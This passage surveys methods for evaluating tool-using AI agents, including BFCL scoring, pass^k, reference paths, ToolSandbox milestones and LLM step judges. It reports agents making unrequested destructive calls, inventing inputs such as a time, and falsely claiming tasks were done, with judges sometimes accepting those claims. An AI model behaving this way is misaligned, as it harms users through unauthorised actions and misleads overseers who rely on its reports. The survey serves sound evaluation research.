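- **Duplicate writes**, where the model repeats a successful write with the same arguments, repeating it can change the state again, and the reference doesn't repeat it.
- **Redundant reads**, where the model repeats a read although nothing has changed in between.
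- **Unconfirmed destructive calls**, with no "yes" from the user earlier in the turn.

A conversation passes the stricter score if it passes BFCL's check and contains no unrequested destructive call and no duplicate write. These are results for the basic category:

| Model | BFCL score (%) | Stricter score (%) | Unrequested destructive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0 | 62.5 | 48 |
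| xLAM-2-3B | 72.5 | 68.5 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5 | 69.0 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0 | 54.5 | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 | 46.5 | 30 |

Among the 11 open models tested, the two scores give almost the same ranking (a rank correlation of 0.98), but the gaps between models change and a different model comes first. In the category where a needed function is missing, models often used a destructive one instead. Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 104 unrequested destructive calls there. Every step resends the whole conversation, so unnecessary steps accounted for 2% to 28% of the input tokens that the open models processed in the basic category.

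The researchers added a scripted user that answers questions, to test whether models ask before acting. Claude Haiku 5.5's mean BFCL score rose from 49.1% to 53.5%, while most other models' scores hardly changed. Haiku's gain came from asking about unclear requests. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, it completed only 6 with every such call confirmed, and no other model completed more than one that way. Labelling functions as destructive in their descriptions made no measurable difference for any of eight models.

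The missing confirmations are weaker evidence of carelessness than they seem, because BFCL's users generally state exactly what they want, and someone who has just said "delete this file" may reasonably consider that permission. The counts also depend on the definition of "destructive". Haiku made 201 unrequested destructive calls across all four categories under the final definition, but 70 under one annotator's. The rankings barely changed under any definition tried.

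### The first failing call

A run can also reach the right state after the environment has rejected some of its calls. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun et al., 2026) replays a run call by call and stops at the first call that can't execute. A call fails if the tool doesn't exist, the arguments don't fit its schema, a precondition doesn't hold in the current state, or the call uses an identifier the agent hasn't obtained. The grader doesn't need a reference path or an LLM judge.

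For a run of $T$ calls, the first-error depth (FED) is the position of the first failing call, or $T+1$ if every call works. Averaging $(\text{FED}-1)/T$ over all runs shows how far agents typically get before something goes wrong. Let $q$ be the share of runs without a failing call, $s$ the success rate among those runs, and $r$ the success rate among the rest, which the paper calls the recovery rate. Then

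$$\Pr(\text{success}) = qs + (1-q)r$$

In one experiment, the open model Llama 4 Maverick attempted 200 multi-turn BFCL tasks while following a plan that nobody had checked. Only 10 runs had no failed calls ($q = 0.05$), and all 10 succeeded ($s = 1$). Of the other 190 runs, 138 also succeeded ($r = 0.73$), so the overall success rate was 74%. In 93% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from a failed call.

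Rezaeian and colleagues tested three models with four kinds of agent on BFCL, on a benchmark called ToolSandbox, and on τ³-bench's airline and retail tasks. For GPT-5.4 on BFCL, three of the agents did as follows:

| Agent | Runs without a failing call | Recovery rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate plan | 69% | 0 of 61 | 61% |
| Unchecked plan | 47% | 88% of 106 | 94% |
| Plan checked by a second model before execution | 94% | 0 of 12 | 94% |

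The two planning agents would rank equal on final success alone, although one made a failing call in more than half of its runs. The recovery rates are harder to interpret. The same model recovered from 88% of failures with an unchecked plan and from none without a plan, so the failures were probably different. On τ³-bench, checking the plan brought no consistent benefit. GPT-5.4 had the fewest runs with a failing call when it had no separate plan (5%), but it succeeded most often with an unchecked plan (51%).

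A failed call may be harmless, as when an agent tries to remove a contact, gets an error and then looks up the missing identifier, losing only a little time. A run can also be wrong even if all its calls execute. Every call executes in all four shop runs, including run D, which never books the return. If the shop's software refused to open an order before an identity check, run C would fail at its first call, and this method would detect the broken rule.

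### Success in one trial and in every trial

An agent that books the return today may fail on the same request tomorrow, so evaluators use two measures to summarise repeated trials. pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ trials succeeds. pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the probability that all $k$ succeed. Both equal the ordinary success rate when $k=1$.

To estimate them, an evaluator runs each task $n$ times, with $n \geq k$, and counts the successes $c$. The estimates are averages over all tasks:

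$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right],\qquad \widehat{\text{pass\textasciicircum}k} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of $k$ trials that contain only successes. Suppose an agent attempts the shop task eight times and leaves the correct return in six. There are $\binom{8}{4}=70$ ways to choose four of the eight trials, and $\binom{6}{4}=15$ of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is $15/70 \approx 0.21$. The estimate of pass@4 is 1, because with only two failures, every group of four contains at least one success.

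Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives an estimate of pass^4 that is too high on average. Here it gives $0.75^4 = 0.32$, which would be right if 0.75 were known to be the agent's true rate, but 0.75 is an estimate from eight trials. Taking the fourth power exaggerates errors upwards more than errors downwards. If the true rate is exactly 0.75, the true pass^4 is 0.32. Over many repetitions of the eight-trial experiment, the fourth-power method would average 0.39, while the counting formula would average 0.32. The counting formula gives only 0.21 for six successes, but it gives 0.50 for seven and 1 for eight, which raise its average to the true value.

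The average over tasks also shows whether failures are random or concentrated in certain tasks. An agent that always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and never on the rest has a pass^4 of 0.75, while one that succeeds 75% of the time on every task has a pass^4 of 0.32. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate fell from about 61% in a single trial to about 25% when it had to succeed in all eight trials. If it had a 61% chance of success on every task, the rate would have fallen to 2%, so GPT-4o must have been quite dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

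Claude Opus 4.5's failures on WebArena, a set of browser tasks, were also concentrated in certain tasks. Anthropic's system card reports a pass@1 of 65.3% and a pass@4 of 72.4%. If every task had the same chance of success and the trials were independent, pass@4 would have been nearly 99%. The model must have kept failing most of the tasks it failed once, either because they were too hard for it or because the tests were faulty. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails all of many trials, the task is usually broken.

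Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that customers rely on. Pass@k doesn't measure the harm that an agent's failed trials can do. For example, it is harder for a shop to undo three refunds to the wrong card than for a programmer to discard three bad patches and keep the fourth.

Even models with very high success rates can be inconsistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try and got at least one success in four in every family. They averaged 85.8% on "family pass^4", which requires consistent success across a family. Across all 18 models, the gap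 between the score for at least one success and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

For the best models, the drop is about what independent mistakes would produce, since a model with a 96% to 98% chance of success on each attempt would succeed on all four 85% to 92% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept only seed questions that at least one of five test models had got wrong, so ordinary easy questions should cause fewer failures. Each question needs only one reply and no tools. An agent with a 97% chance of getting each step right would complete ten steps without a mistake only 74% of the time, if its errors were independent and it never repaired one.

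## Comparing a trajectory with a reference path

The trajectory can show that run C skipped the identity check, but the shop's database cannot. One way to grade a trajectory is to write down the calls a good agent would make and compare each run with that list. The verdict depends on how strictly the comparison treats order and extra calls.

### Matching rules

Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents*, the documentation of a commercial evaluation service, defines three pass-or-fail rules:

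- Exact match: the run makes the reference calls in the reference order, and no others.
- In-order match: the run makes all the reference calls in the reference order, possibly with other calls in between.
- Any-order match: the run makes all the reference calls in any order, possibly with other calls as well.

*Evaluation Criteria* for ADK, Google's kit for building agents, describes the same three rules, with exact match as the default. It suggests any-order match when the sequence doesn't matter, such as when an agent runs five searches. LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* adds a "subset" rule, which catches agents that do more than they should by passing only runs that make no calls outside the reference. In the shop example, it passes both bad runs, C and D, because neither makes a call outside the reference.

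Google Cloud also offers two graded scores. Precision is the share of the run's calls that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference calls that appear in the run. F1 combines them. If the run has $n$ calls, the reference has $m$, and a program can pair up $k$ of them one to one, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{k}{n},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{k}{m},\qquad F_1=\frac{2k}{n+m}$$

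The reference path for the shop task is `verify_identity`, `get_order`, `get_policy`, `return_item`.

| Run | Exact | In order | Any order | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | Fail | Fail | Pass | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| C | Fail | Fail | Fail | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| D | Fail | Fail | Fail | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Run B fails the in-order rule only because it reads the policy first. It loses precision because it fetches the order twice, while the reference path fetches it once.

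That loss depends on counting each reference call only once. Google Cloud says to count the run's actions that "also appear in the reference trajectory". Read literally, this includes both fetches and gives run B a precision of 1. *AuditKIT* (2026), a paper on an evaluation toolkit, avoids the problem by pairing each call with at most one reference call.

It also searches for the largest set of pairs instead of accepting the first fit. Suppose a reference contains `get_order("W2378")` and `get_order("W2378", items=True)`, the agent makes both calls, and the matching rule tolerates extra arguments. The agent's longer call fits either reference call, but its shorter call fits only the shorter one. A program that accepts the first fit could pair the agent's longer call with the shorter reference call, leave the agent's shorter call and the longer reference call unmatched, and mark down a correct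 run.

### What overlap scores miss

Run D has a higher F1 than run C (0.86 against 0.67), although C booked the return and D didn't. C also broke the identity rule, but F1 doesn't measure whether a run follows the rules. C scores lower because it left out two of the reference calls, and leaving out any other two would have lowered its score by the same amount. F1 also can't separate D from a run E that verifies the customer, opens the order and books the return, but skips `get_policy` because the policy is already in its instructions. Both runs share three calls with the reference and score 0.86, even though E's customer gets a refund and D's gets a false message.

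Overlap scores give every call the same weight. Most steps in a τ-bench run change no data, so an agent can omit the decisive call and still match most of the reference path.

In *GISAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on geographic data tasks, agents carried out 68% to 83% of the required operations but solved only 12% to 33% of the tasks. The two measures ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), so overlap can be useful for comparing models. But it greatly overstates how often they succeed, and a correlation between model averages doesn't show whether a particular high-overlap run succeeded. The benchmark uses overlap as a diagnostic and bases its main score on the output.

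A rubric can weight mistakes differently. Strands Agents, another toolkit, gives the three matching rules to an LLM judge as helper programs. One of its sample rubrics awards 1 for the right sequence, 0.5 for the right tools in the wrong order, and 0 for missing steps. Applied strictly, this rubric scores A at 1, B at 0.5, and both C and D at 0. D no longer outranks C, but B loses half its credit for a harmless change of order.

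### References that allow more than one path

The shop's reference path fixes the order of calls more strictly than the task requires. A dependency graph keeps only the necessary orderings, with an arrow from each call to any call that must come after it. The shop's graph could have arrows from `verify_identity` to `get_order`, and from both `get_order` and `get_policy` to `return_item`. The agent may read the policy at any point before booking the return, so the four calls can come in three different orders. If extra reads are allowed, runs A and B pass, while C and D fail because they are missing required calls.

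*MCPToolBench++* (Fan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applies such graphs to tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside services. In one example, the user wants a chart of the biggest gainers on four stock exchanges. The agent can make the four `get_top_change_stocks` calls in parallel, but `plot_chart` needs all their results. The metric, "AST DAG accuracy", extends the call matching used in BFCL to a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a graph whose arrows never form a loop. The definition requires a match on the last calls of each task. In the shop example, that means matching only `return_item`, so run C would pass.

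Even this check can reject a valid solution. Fan and colleagues noticed that some models plan a journey with one call that accepts addresses, while others first convert both addresses to coordinates and then request the route. The last calls have different arguments, so a strict comparison with one reference accepts only one of these solutions.

The test maker can also list several acceptable routes. *AuditKIT* scores each run against the route it resembles most, and warns that this score is optimistic because the program chooses the route after seeing the run. Each added route also makes a bad run more likely to score well.

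In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) build the reference from successful runs instead. They collected 2,614 runs by coding agents on 60 software repair tasks and merged at least five passing runs per task into a graph. Runs share a branch while they do equivalent things, such as searching for the same text with different commands, and split where their strategies differ. A run is never scored against a graph that includes it.

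Coverage of this graph separated passing from failing runs only moderately, with an AUROC of 0.72. Adding measures of how orderly the run was raised this to 0.77. Comparing each run with its closest match among individual passing runs did slightly better, at 0.81, so merging the runs gave no advantage in predicting success. Sahoo and colleagues prefer the graph because it shows where a run departed from known solutions. Some departures were valid, and they classed 15 of the 122 passing runs with the lowest quality ratings as valid solutions by another route.

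### Milestones, forbidden events and partial credit

A test maker can also leave most of the path open and specify a few events that must happen. Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, a benchmark from Apple with 1,032 scenarios, call these events milestones. In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

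1. The settings database shows that cellular service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the correct arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls `send_message` with the correct arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains the right number and roughly the right text, after milestone 3.

The agent may try to send the message too early, get an error and recover, because the grader looks for the best match anywhere in the run. Let $v_1,\dots,v_m$ be the milestones and $s_j$ the recorded state and messages at turn $j$. A function $f$ assigns each milestone to a turn, in an order that the dependency graph allows, and $\text{sim}$ measures their similarity from 0 to 1. Then

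$$\text{score}_{+}=\max_f \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{sim}\left(v_i,s_{f(i)}\right),\qquad \text{score}=\text{score}_{+}\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{score}_{-}=0]$$

The similarity is either 0 or 1 for a setting such as cellular service, and a measure of word overlap for the message text. An agent that turns on the service and finds the contact but then runs out of turns would score $(1+1+0+0)/4=0.5$.

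The term $\text{score}_{-}$ is the same calculation for "minefields", events that must not happen. If the agent triggers one, its whole score becomes zero. In one scenario, the agent needs the current time but has no tool to get it. GPT-4 triggered a minefield by making up a time and passing it to a tool that computes time differences.

Like BFCL's irrelevance items, minefields can reward inactivity. In scenarios where a necessary tool was missing, the small model Mistral-7B scored 76.8 and GPT-4o scored 42.0, although their overall scores were 29.8 and 73.0. Lu and colleagues call Mistral-7B's high score a side effect rather than a real strength.

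If each of the four reference calls in the shop becomes a milestone, with the orderings from the dependency graph, runs A and B score 1, C scores 0.5 and D scores 0.75. Adding a minefield for opening an order while the customer is unverified lowers C to zero. (ToolSandbox itself doesn't cover authentication.)

Run D's 0.75 makes sense as a measure of progress. Anthropic recommends partial credit for almost the same case, in which a support agent identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund, because that agent is better than one that fails immediately. A progress rate records the share of milestones reached after each step. Run D's rate goes from 0.25 to 0.5 to 0.75 and stops, while an agent stuck at 0.25 for thirty steps probably has a different fault. In *GroundEval*, Flynt (2026) credits the 2024 benchmark AgentBoard with introducing such detailed progress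 measures.

Partial credit becomes a problem when evaluators count it as success. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) counts a ToolSandbox scenario as a success if its score exceeds 0.55, a threshold taken from earlier work. Run D would count as a success under this rule. *CIPO* (2026) uses an LLM judge that answers "yes", "partial" or "no". Its headline success rate includes the partial verdicts, although it also reports the strict rate.

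Weighted sums have a related weakness. *EnvFactory* (2026) trains agents with a reward that combines path and state:

$$R=\alpha R_{\text{traj}}+(1-\alpha)R_{\text{state}}-\gamma P_{\text{length}}$$

Here $R_{\text{traj}}$ measures the match with the reference calls, $R_{\text{state}}$ measures the match with the reference state, and $P_{\text{length}}$ penalises unnecessarily long runs. With F1 as the path score, equal weights and no length penalty, the shop runs would score 1.00, 0.94, 0.83 and 0.43. Run D scores lowest, but run C still gets most of the credit even though it opened a stranger's order. If breaking a rule should fail the run, the score needs to be multiplied by zero when that happens, as in ToolSandbox.

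### What TRAJECT-Bench measures

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these path-based tests, with 5,670 queries and 1,228 tools from ten areas such as travel, finance and music. Its reference paths are either unordered sets of independent calls or chains in which each call needs an earlier result, such as finding a city's hotels and then the details of one hotel. To make the reference paths less ambiguous, the researchers removed duplicate tools so that each function had a single correct tool, though real collections of tools may contain duplicates.

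Each set of independent calls has two queries. The simple one states what the tools need to know, for example that the hotels should be sorted by review score. The hard one hints at it, asking for hotels with a "good record". "Exact match" here compares only the names of the tools. Separate scores cover the share of reference tools that the model included, the arguments, and the final answer, which an LLM judge compares with the reference. These are some of the results for independent calls, in percent:

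| Model | Exact match, simple | Exact match, hard | Tools included, hard | Correct answer, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1 | 44.2 | 65.2 | 49.8 |
| Claude 4 | 84.6 | 44.5 | 66.8 | 51.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 81.5 | 32.1 | 66.6 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.7 | 15.5 | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 67.6 | 13.5 | 55.4 | 24.6 |

On hard queries, models usually found more than half of the tools but rarely all of them. Performance fell as paths grew longer, most steeply between three and five tools. Models sometimes confused similar tools, such as two music searches, or ignored whether a tool's parameters suited the request. They also made unnecessary calls. When asked about an airport in Zurich, one model also fetched the codes of every airport in the list, which was wasteful but harmless.

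The last column suggests that exact match undercounts success. GPT-5 mini answered 38.0% of the hard queries correctly but matched the reference tools on only 15.5%, so it answered at least 22.5% of them correctly without an exact match. It may have used extra or different tools or already known the answer, and the judge may have made mistakes. He and colleagues note that models can answer from memory after calling the wrong tools, and see this as a reason to grade the path separately. That is reasonable for a developer who wants to know whether the model can use its tools, though the mismatches may not matter to a user who wants the answer.

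The scores also depend on which tools the model sees. Claude 4 matched 44.5% of hard queries when it saw every tool in the relevant area, but about 3% when a search program picked 20 of those tools based on the query's wording. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) points out that the benchmark mainly requires all the calls in one reply. It therefore tests planning more than reacting to results, although He and colleagues also ran Claude models as step-by-step agents.

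### The case against fixed sequences

Anthropic's engineers found that checking for a particular sequence of tool calls makes tests brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't anticipate. They conclude that grading what the agent produced is often better than grading the path it took. *DynSTEER* (2026) similarly objects that matching against a single path penalises legitimate exploration. *EnvFactory* gives examples: independent reads can come in any order, and two equally good runs may ask a search tool for different numbers of results.

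The advice to grade the product has a gap, since it would pass run C, whose product is perfect. Anthropic's refund example covers part of this gap by requiring calls to `verify_identity`, `process_refund` and `send_confirmation`. But the list doesn't specify an order, so an agent could issue the refund before verifying the customer and still pass. Requiring specific calls can also reject correct work. The guide's sample test for a coding agent requires an `edit_file` call, so it would fail an agent that made the same correction with a shell command. Anthropic includes that check for illustration and says that coding tests usually rely on unit tests and a rubric for code quality.

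### Enforcing only the order that a rule requires

One reply is to check the path only where a rule depends on it. In the shop, the grader would require a successful identity check before the first call that opens or changes the order, as well as a correct end state. It would ignore the rest of the path.

Runs A and B pass this test. Run C fails because it opens the order without an identity check, and run D fails because no return exists. Any-order match gives the same results for these four runs, but partly by luck, as runs E and F show. Run F opens the order first, then verifies the customer, reads the policy and books the return.

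| Run | Any-order match | Dependency graph | Identity rule plus state check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| C | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| D | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| E (skips the policy lookup) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| F (verifies too late) | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The rule-based grader judges all six correctly if the shop doesn't require a policy lookup. It should read the result of `verify_identity`, because a failed check still appears in the list of calls, and confirm that the agent checked the customer who owns the order. If customers can also prove their identity by logging in, the grader should look for a verified status rather than a particular call. Rules about what the agent tells the customer need another grader, as does efficiency, since an agent that fetched the order forty times would pass this one.

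Some tasks need rules about what an agent reads, even when it changes nothing. An agent that reports "no such document exists" should have looked in the places where the document would be. Flynt's GroundEval tests this with a contract that lists required checks, off-limits evidence and time boundaries, but no sequence of actions. In one case, an agent denied that a page existed without opening it, although the page was on the contract's list of required checks. The program scored the agent's answer 0 and its path 0.27.

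GroundEval handles violations less strictly than the shop rule. It multiplies the score by $(1-v)^2$, where $v$ is the fraction of tool calls that are violations. One forbidden call among two reduces the score by 75%, but one among twenty reduces it by only about 10%. An agent could therefore reduce the penalty by making extra harmless calls. That may be acceptable for minor violations, but not for opening a stranger's order.

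### What a reference costs and when it goes stale

Writing reference paths takes skilled work. For ToolSandbox, one expert wrote the scenarios and milestones, and another played the agent to check that they worked. The team then ran at least four rounds of tests with several models. They saved effort by starting from simple scenarios, adding complications one at a time, and reusing milestones for reworded requests. Lu and colleagues still say that writing milestones, which took "many iterations", is an obstacle to expanding the benchmark.

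Building references from successful runs replaces some of that work with computation, but it fails where agents rarely succeed. Thirteen of the 60 tasks in AgentLens had too few passing runs to build a graph, so the method tends to leave out the hardest tasks. Flynt's program drafts a contract from an observed run, and a person then corrects it. If the agent skipped a necessary check in that run, the draft omits it too, and the reviewer has to notice the omission. Flynt therefore advises drafting from a representative batch of runs.

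A reference path becomes outdated when the tools or policies change, or when a newer model finds a shorter route. If the shop merged `get_order` and `get_policy` into one tool, the exact, in-order and any-order rules would all fail every good run that used it. The state check would be unaffected, and the identity rule would need only the new tool's name. ADK recommends path matching for regression tests, which look for unintended changes after an update. A mismatch is useful in these tests even if the new path is valid, because it shows the developer that the agent's behaviour has changed. Someone still has to read the run to decide whether to fix the agent or the reference.

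## Judging each step without a reference path

A step-level judge reads a run and grades each step, so nobody has to write or maintain a reference path. This helps most when a task has many good solutions. Five independent searches can be run in 120 orders, and an agent may choose tools that the writer of a dependency graph left out. In *Beyond the Final Answer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) examined GTA, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and found several valid paths for requests that came with only one reference. They consider it prohibitively expensive to annotate every valid path.

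### One label per step

The judge is usually an LLM. It receives the task, the tool definitions and the complete trajectory. For each of the agent's steps it answers roughly this question: given what the agent knew at the time, did the step help? Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, use three labels:

- **+1**: the step is correct and clearly advances the task, for example by calling the right tool or correcting an earlier mistake.
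- **0**: the step is reasonable but adds little, for example because it repeats known information or requests a web page that turns out to be down.
- **−1**: the step is wrong or harmful. The agent may have misread a result, invented evidence, broken a policy or repeated a failed action without changing anything.

Once a step gets −1, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task.

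If each tool call and the closing message count as one step, runs B and D of the shop task get these labels:

| Run | Labels, in order | Share of +1 | Mean label | First −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | +1, +1, +1, 0, +1, +1 | 83% | 0.83 | None |
| D | +1, +1, +1, −1 | 75% | 0.50 | Step 4 |

Run B's second `get_order` call is neutral because it returns what the agent already knows. Run D's closing message is incorrect because no tool result shows a return. (Run C would get −1 throughout, since it starts by breaking the identity rule and its later steps depend on that.)

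The evaluator has to turn the labels into a score. The share of +1 labels is nearly the same for B, which booked the return, and D, which didn't. The mean label differs more between them, and the first −1 shows where D went wrong. The share of +1 labels can also favour agents that give up. Of the five agents in AgentProcessBench, the small model Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often stopped early on hard tasks, before it could make more mistakes.

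Step labels can still help choose among several runs of the same task. Fan and colleagues took eight runs for each of a set of research questions and used DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as the judge. Taking the first run that the judge considered successful solved 56.6% of the tasks. Using the step labels as well raised this to 64.2%. Those percentages match 30 and 34 tasks out of 53, so the gain is about four tasks.

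### How well people and models agree on the labels

AgentProcessBench contains 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 labelled steps. Its 200 tasks come in equal numbers from HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages), GAIA (research questions that require web searches and files), BFCL and τ²-bench. Two trained annotators labelled each trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Their Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.767. They settled their disagreements by discussion.

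The annotators could see labels suggested by three language models, which may have influenced them. To test this, a separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without the suggestions and agreed with the original labels on 84% of steps. The suggestions could explain some of the five-point difference, but so could the difficulty of labelling without help. The final labels matched each model's suggestions only 67% to 72% of the time, so the annotators weren't simply copying them.

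Twenty models then tried to reproduce the human labels. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Judge | Steps labelled correctly | First error located correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4 | 42.1 |

The second column also counts a run as correct if the judge and the annotators agree that it contains no error. Because most steps are correct, a judge that gave +1 to every step would score roughly 60% in the first column, going by the published shares of each label. Llama 3.3 70B scored below this baseline, and Qwen3-30B only a little above it.

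Judges gave +1 too often and had the most trouble with neutral steps. Their accuracy also fell on the longest quarter of the trajectories in each source benchmark, by 4 to 13 points on individual steps and by 11 to 22 points on the first error.

### Comparing each thought with the evidence so far

One reason judges struggle with long runs is that the relevant facts lie scattered through the transcript. TRACE, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, collects them in an "evidence bank". After each step $t$, a program adds a record of the tool $a_t$, its input $i_t$ and the result $o_t$, so that the bank is

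$$\mathcal{E}_t=\{(a_1,i_1,o_1),\dots,(a_t,i_t,o_t)\}$$

An LLM judge then uses the bank for three measurements:

- **Hallucination**: does the agent's written thought at step $t$ follow from $\mathcal{E}_{t-1}$? The score is the share of thoughts that don't.
- **Efficiency**: which records does the final answer need? If $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the smallest sufficient set and the run has $n$ records, efficiency is $|\mathcal{E}_{\min}|/|\mathcal{E}_n|$. TRACE computes this only for runs with a correct answer.
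- **Adaptivity**: after a tool fails, does the agent acknowledge the failure and try a sensible alternative?

Nothing in the bank supports run D's claim of a booked return, so TRACE would flag it if the judge treats the closing message like a thought. Run B has an efficiency of 4/5 if the judge discards only the repeated read. But the definition counts only what the final answer needs, and run B's closing message follows from the result of `return_item` alone. A literal reading therefore makes the identity check unnecessary and lowers the efficiency to 1/5. This measure suits questions better than tasks in which the agent must act with care.

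To test TRACE, Kim and colleagues started from GTA's reference paths, reordered independent calls to create additional valid paths, and then inserted unnecessary steps, unsupported thoughts and tool failures. They knew where each flaw was, so they could check the judge's labels. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged with the evidence bank instead of the plain transcript, its accuracy rose from 86.1% to 94.6% on efficiency and from 89.7% to 95.2% on hallucination. The small model Llama 3.1 8B gained about 15 points on efficiency but reached only 70.5%.

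Real mistakes may be much harder to find than planted ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to find the step where a run went wrong. It found the exact step in 90.9% of runs with planted errors but in only 27.1% of runs that had failed naturally. The gap may also reflect other differences between the two sets, since the natural failures averaged 27 steps, compared with 6 for the planted ones, and the program had far fewer of them to learn from. Even so, it is a good reason to distrust accuracy figures that come only from planted errors.

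### From steps to subgoals to tasks

A judge can also answer narrower questions. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. It splits 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which the agent can attempt only after finishing earlier ones. A language model drafted the subgoals and people corrected them. The subgoals resemble ToolSandbox's milestones.

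For each step, the judge identifies which subgoal the step targets and assesses whether that subgoal is feasible, whether the step makes progress on it and whether the step completes it. A subgoal counts as completed if at least one step completes it, and the task score is the percentage of completed subgoals. An agent that finishes nine of ten subgoals scores 90%, even though a check of the final file might give it zero. One weakness of this rule is that an agent keeps the credit for a subgoal it completes and later undoes.

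The table shows how closely the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning, and a second person each matched the human labels. The first four rows use macro-F1, which averages F1 over the possible answers so that a judge can't score well by always giving the most common one. Each question in these rows counts only where the previous question was answered correctly.

| What the grader decides | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second person |
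|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the step targets | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Whether the subgoal is feasible | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Whether the step makes progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Whether the step completes the subgoal | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Final status of each subgoal (% correct) | 94.1 | 95.6 |
| Task score (100 minus the average error in points) | 93.0 | 96.0 |

The judge's task score is within three points of a person's, but its answers about feasibility and progress are much worse. The task score depends only on completion, which is easier to see. The judge is therefore reliable for measuring how far an agent got, but much less so for deciding which steps wasted time.

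Wang and colleagues think that feasibility and progress are partly a matter of opinion. A menu option may seem not to exist until somebody opens the right submenu, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a code change that adds both a feature and a bug is progress. The judge also errs toward calling subgoals feasible. It labeled 5% of them infeasible, while people labeled 15% infeasible. But grading the whole set with the judge cost only about $250, while human annotators needed 5 to 20 hours per task.

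### Judges of web agents since 2025

Many evaluators skip the individual steps and ask a judge for one verdict on the whole trajectory. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on web agents. Experts labelled 1,302 trajectories from five benchmarks for success, side effects and pointless repetition, and 12 LLM judges tried to predict the labels. The best judge, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed were failures. It recognised 83% of the true successes. The benchmarks' own rule-based graders were more precise, at 83.8%, but recognised only 56% of the successes. One of these graders failed an agent for answering in a full sentence when the expected answer was "Acadia National Park".

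Judges often accepted the agent's account of its own actions. One agent had to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one from the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. Side effects were even harder to judge. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini reported one, it was right only about 7% of the time.

Later work reduced the false passes considerably. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a judge called the Universal Verifier, which makes four main changes:

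1. It writes a rubric from the task alone, before seeing the run, so that the criteria don't adapt to what the agent happened to do.
2. For each criterion it selects the most relevant screenshots from the whole run, and trusts them over the agent's claims.
3. It gives separate scores for process and outcome. An agent that does everything right until a login page blocks it can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome.
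4. It looks separately for side effects that the user didn't ask for, such as an extra item in the shopping cart.

The researchers compared it with two older judges on 140 runs labelled in-house and 106 labelled by an outside firm. The table gives the percentage of failed runs that each judge passed and the percentage of successful runs that it failed.

| Judge and model | False passes, in-house | False fails, in-house | False passes, outside | False fails, outside |
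|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45 | 24 | 60 | 12 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10 | 44 | 28 | 18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22 | 33 | 40 | 12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7 | 57 | 26 | 29 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1 | 32 | 8 | 31 |

Using a newer model made the older judges stricter, which mostly replaced false passes with false fails. The Universal Verifier had the fewest false passes on both sets, but it rejected nearly a third of the successful runs.

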